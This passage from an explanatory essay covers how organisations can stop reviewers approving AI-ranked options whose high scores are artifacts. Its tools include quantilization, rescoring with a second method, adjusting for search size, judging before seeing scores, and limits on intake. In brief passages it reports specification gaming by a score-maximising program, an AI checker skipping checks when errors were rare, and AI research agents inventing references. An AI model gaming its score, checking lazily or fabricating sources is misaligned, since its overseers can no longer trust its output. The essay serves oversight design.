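Even a shortlist that is 60% artifacts is a large improvement, because it gives the reviewer other options to approve. A reviewer with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would approve six artifacts and 36 other options, so artifacts would make up 14% of the approved set instead of all of it.

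Random picks look far better in the table, but they also give up the most if the top of the ranking turns out to be sound. In that case, spreading picks across ranges still includes 20 of the very best, while a random draw from the top 1% of a billion will almost certainly include none of the top 100. Lyu and colleagues point out that the top million molecules in a search of a billion may have very similar scores, so picking from that far down might lose little. But the top 1% is ten million molecules, and many of those are probably worse.

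The loss in quality from picking at random among high scorers is easier to see in hiring. With 10,000 applicants and a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the top five applicants should average about 1.8 standard deviations above the pool's mean on the target, and five random picks from the top 100 about 1.3. But if five applicants have found a trick that beats every honest score, taking the top five selects all of them, while the random draw has a 77% chance of selecting none.

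The value of the swap depends on the kind of error in the score. If the errors are just luck, the company loses half a standard deviation per hire with no benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar objection to having AI agents optimise less hard, arguing that the benefit probably wouldn't justify the loss of performance across the board. The objection is weaker for a shortlist, because the company can look at the top scorers first and spread its picks only if many of them are bad.

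The guarantee is useful only if harmful options are rare in the pool, since a trick that one applicant in 100 uses could fill the whole top 1%. When harm comes from a combination of choices, the factors for each choice multiply, so two separate picks from the top 10% could do up to 100 times the harm of two random picks. MIRI's summary lists repeated decisions among the method's weak points.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Programs that copied only the higher-scoring human demonstrations did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. But on only one task did they clearly beat a program that copied all the demonstrations, and they did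 somewhat worse than it on the other two. Carey also showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can understate an option's value, but not on how far it can overstate it.

### Rescoring with a second method

Picking options from lower in the ranking avoids artifacts without identifying them. A second scoring method can identify them if it makes different mistakes from the first, which lets the organisation keep the good options at the top.

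The best test of this is the recheck of AmpC molecules mentioned earlier, published by Shoichet's laboratory and its collaborators in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024). Their second method calculates the effect of the surrounding water differently from the first. For most molecules that worked, the two scores were related in a similar way, and the team flagged molecules that didn't fit this pattern as likely artifacts. The team then had 128 high scorers made. None of the 39 flagged ones worked, compared with 57% of the other 89.

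Both d and f can be calculated in this case, which is unusual. The second method had flagged 39 of the 77 molecules that didn't work, so d was 51%. It had flagged none of the 51 that worked, so f was zero in this sample and, with 95% confidence, below about 6%. Rejecting the flagged molecules would have raised the hit rate from 40% to 57%. The second method is therefore a tail filter, although it missed about half of the failures. The team chose the mixture of flagged and unflagged molecules, so the 40% is not the hit rate of an ordinary search.

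The method sometimes discards a good molecule. According to Practical Fragments, the team applied it to earlier searches against nine targets, where it flagged between 7% and 19% of the high scorers. For six targets, none of the flagged molecules was a strong hit, but for each of the other three, one was potent.

Checks that need much more computing aren't necessarily better. The team tried two. One found 37 of the 39 artifacts and flagged no working molecules. The other found at most 24 and flagged nine molecules that worked.

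Newer methods can perform worse than older ones. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* scored 1,293 tested AmpC molecules with two AI models that predict how molecules and proteins fit together. Docking ranked a molecule that worked above one that didn't 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2 and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3. These figures are for each method used alone, so a weaker method might still help as a second check if it fails on different molecules.

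Reviewers who make different mistakes can catch more errors together than any of them would alone. The best of Litvak's AI reviewers missed 29 of the 100 errors, but together they missed only seven. However, pooling objections also increases false alarms. If five reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good papers, independently of one another, 41% of good papers will draw at least one objection.

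For a recruiter, phoning a former manager counts as rescoring, but running a second program that also reads the wording of the CV probably doesn't. The company should do the check before it draws up the shortlist, so that good applicants can take the places of those who fail. The software should not use the check's score when it searches for options. If it generates options and looks for those that do well on both scores, it will find ones that score well on both without being good.

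### Telling the reviewer how many options the software searched

Dashboards rarely show whether a score of 95 is the best of ten options or the best of a million. Finance has a method for taking the number of options into account, because investors often see only the winner of a large search. For example, an analyst can test thousands of trading rules on past prices and present the one that would have made the most money.

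Investors commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns vary. In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published the "deflated Sharpe ratio", which corrects for the number of strategies tried. They calculate how good the best of N strategies would look if none of them had any skill. If the estimated ratios follow a bell curve around zero and are independent, then, in standard deviations,

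expected best ≈ 0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))

where z(x) is again the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it. They then compare the winner with this figure instead of with zero, allowing for how long its record is and how unevenly its returns are distributed.

The table gives the true averages, which the formula matches to within a few hundredths.

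| Strategies tried (N) | How good the best worthless strategy looks | Chance that at least one worthless strategy looks 4 standard deviations good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | Nearly 100% |

A result 4 standard deviations above the mean is remarkable after ten attempts, but the best of a million attempts would, on average, be higher by chance alone.

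The number of attempts should include discarded searches, and it shouldn't count near-copies separately. A language model wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic for Si and colleagues, but only about 200 were distinct, so the best idea was closer to the best of 200 than the best of 4,000.

Applicants, unlike worthless trading strategies, differ in real merit, so the winner from a larger pool may well be better, even though its score is more inflated. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best of a million applicants scores 4.9 and should turn out about 2.4 standard deviations above average. A dashboard could show the 2.4 instead, which would stop recruiters from being overawed by the 4.9. But it wouldn't help them see which of the five names is the bad one, or correct for artifacts, whose true value has little to do with their score.

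Nobody seems to have tested whether telling human reviewers N makes them better at rejecting false high scorers. Telling them would probably make them stricter with every option, which would raise f as well as d.

Telling reviewers how many bad options to expect may affect them more directly, and not always for the better. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model checked another's drafts, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. The checker could look up figures in the company's accounts, and the researchers told it the true error rate. It checked more when errors were common. When only 2% of drafts had an error, it checked nothing in three cases out of four. The experiment involved no people, but a busy recruiter who learns that 98% of the list is fine has the same incentive.

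### Judging before seeing the ranking

If the reviewer doesn't see the score until after deciding, the decision should be independent of it. The evidence that this works is mixed, and much depends on what happens to that first decision afterwards.

In the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better in the end than those who saw it straight away, because many of them abandoned correct answers. The *EduPanel* experts were much harder to mislead. They rated every video before seeing the software's scores and could then revise their ratings. On the items with planted errors, they revised 21% of their 312 ratings, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score, which is about 11 ratings, or 4% of the total.

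Several differences could account for this. The researchers told the experts that the software could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, while the physicians had heard that their AI was 96% accurate. The AI in the heart-sound trial also kept getting worse, whereas most of the teaching-video scores were reasonable. Neither result proves much about judging first, because the *EduPanel* study had no group that saw the scores from the start.

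*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect in tests of AI agents that carried out economic research from start to finish. In one version, a person approved the research question and then the statistical method before seeing the final estimates, and decided at the end whether to publish. That version also used ordinary code instead of the AI to process the data. Of 100 runs with these controls, 16 ended in a critical failure, such as an invented reference or an unsound method, compared with 72 of 100 runs without them.

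The human decisions account for only part of that gap. In a smaller experiment, the researchers switched the human decisions and the data-processing code on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination.

| | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code processes the data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI processes the data | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Adding up the rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 without, a gap that could still be chance.

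The definition of failure also favours the human decisions. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study. That is reasonable when the aim is to keep bad research out of print, but the paper doesn't report how often people rejected good studies, so f is unknown. In one of its examples, early judgement didn't catch the flaw. The person approved a question about Chinese health insurance and vetoed the study only after the data had shown that its central assumption was false.

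If reviewers judge each option before seeing the AI's output, an organisation could get more from that step by keeping their first decision. In the heart-sound trial, using the physicians' first answers would have avoided the damage. But this would also lose the benefit of good advice. On items without planted errors, the *EduPanel* experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the software's scores. A compromise is to let reviewers change their minds but have a second person review every rejection that turns into an approval.

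Shortlists pose an extra difficulty because being on the list is already a recommendation. A company could hide who was shortlisted by giving the recruiter ten files in random order, five from the shortlist and five from lower down. The recruiter would have twice as much to read, but the company would learn whether the recruiter prefers the shortlisted applicants without knowing which ones they are.

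### Fewer decisions and limits on intake

Each of these checks takes time, which reviewers with hundreds of options don't have. An organisation can give them more time per decision by asking for fewer decisions or by accepting fewer options.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. Bundling commands into plans also means that more of the decisions involve something dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about 2% of 20-command plans contain one, so a reviewer sees something worth rejecting in about 20 times as large a share of decisions and can spend 20 times as long on each. The drawbacks are that one bad step may be hard to spot among 19 good ones, that rejecting the plan delays all 20, and that the agent may later do something the plan didn't mention. Nobody seems to have planted dangerous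 steps in both plans and single requests to see which way people catch more.

Limiting intake moves some of the work to the people who submit. For example, a scientific conference with too many papers to review could cap the number each author may submit, publish every submission under its authors' names, and ask for a short video of an author explaining the work.

The video would probably help reviewers most, because an author who can't explain a proof has probably not checked it, and the paper's polish doesn't show that. Publishing the submissions would also make it embarrassing to send in careless work.

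A cap may not keep the total down, though. A limit of five papers per author doesn't affect authors who send one or two each, so if AI helps twice as many people write a paper, submissions could still double. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would then get about half as much attention.

Redesigning the reviewer's job may help more than redesigning the screen. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether it mattered. Faas and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to the lack of any visible link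 between the tutors' feedback and the assistant's behaviour, which no interface could supply. They didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught. Airport officers have told other researchers that their work is more engaging with a system that plants weapons for them to find and shows them at once whether they succeeded.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

An organisation can't tell what to fix from a low detection rate alone. It can find out more by giving reviewers similar planted items under different conditions, for example with and without the score, or early and late in the day.

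| What the organisation finds | Likely failure | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss the plants even with plenty of time and no score | The flaw doesn't show in the material | A second method with different errors, or new evidence such as a phone call | Money, and some good options wrongly flagged |
| Reviewers catch the plants only when the score is hidden | The ranking sways them | Judge first, and keep a record of the first decision | More reading, and less benefit from good advice |
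| Reviewers catch the plants only when they have time | Overload | Fewer, larger decisions or a limit on intake | Bad steps hidden in bundles, or good options turned away |
| Reviewers catch the plants only when bad options are common | Rarity | Continuous planting of many kinds of flaw | Time spent on fakes |
| Reviewers catch most plants, but most of the approved options are still bad | Artifacts fill the shortlist | Rescore before making the shortlist, or pick from further down | Some of the best options lost |
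| Approved options are decent but fall short of their scores | Lucky scores | Show the number searched and an adjusted score | Little, but it won't reveal which options are bad |

Adding a second scoring method can make the remaining bad options easier to miss, because they become rarer. A company that adds one should therefore test its recruiters again, using planted bad options that the new method doesn't catch.
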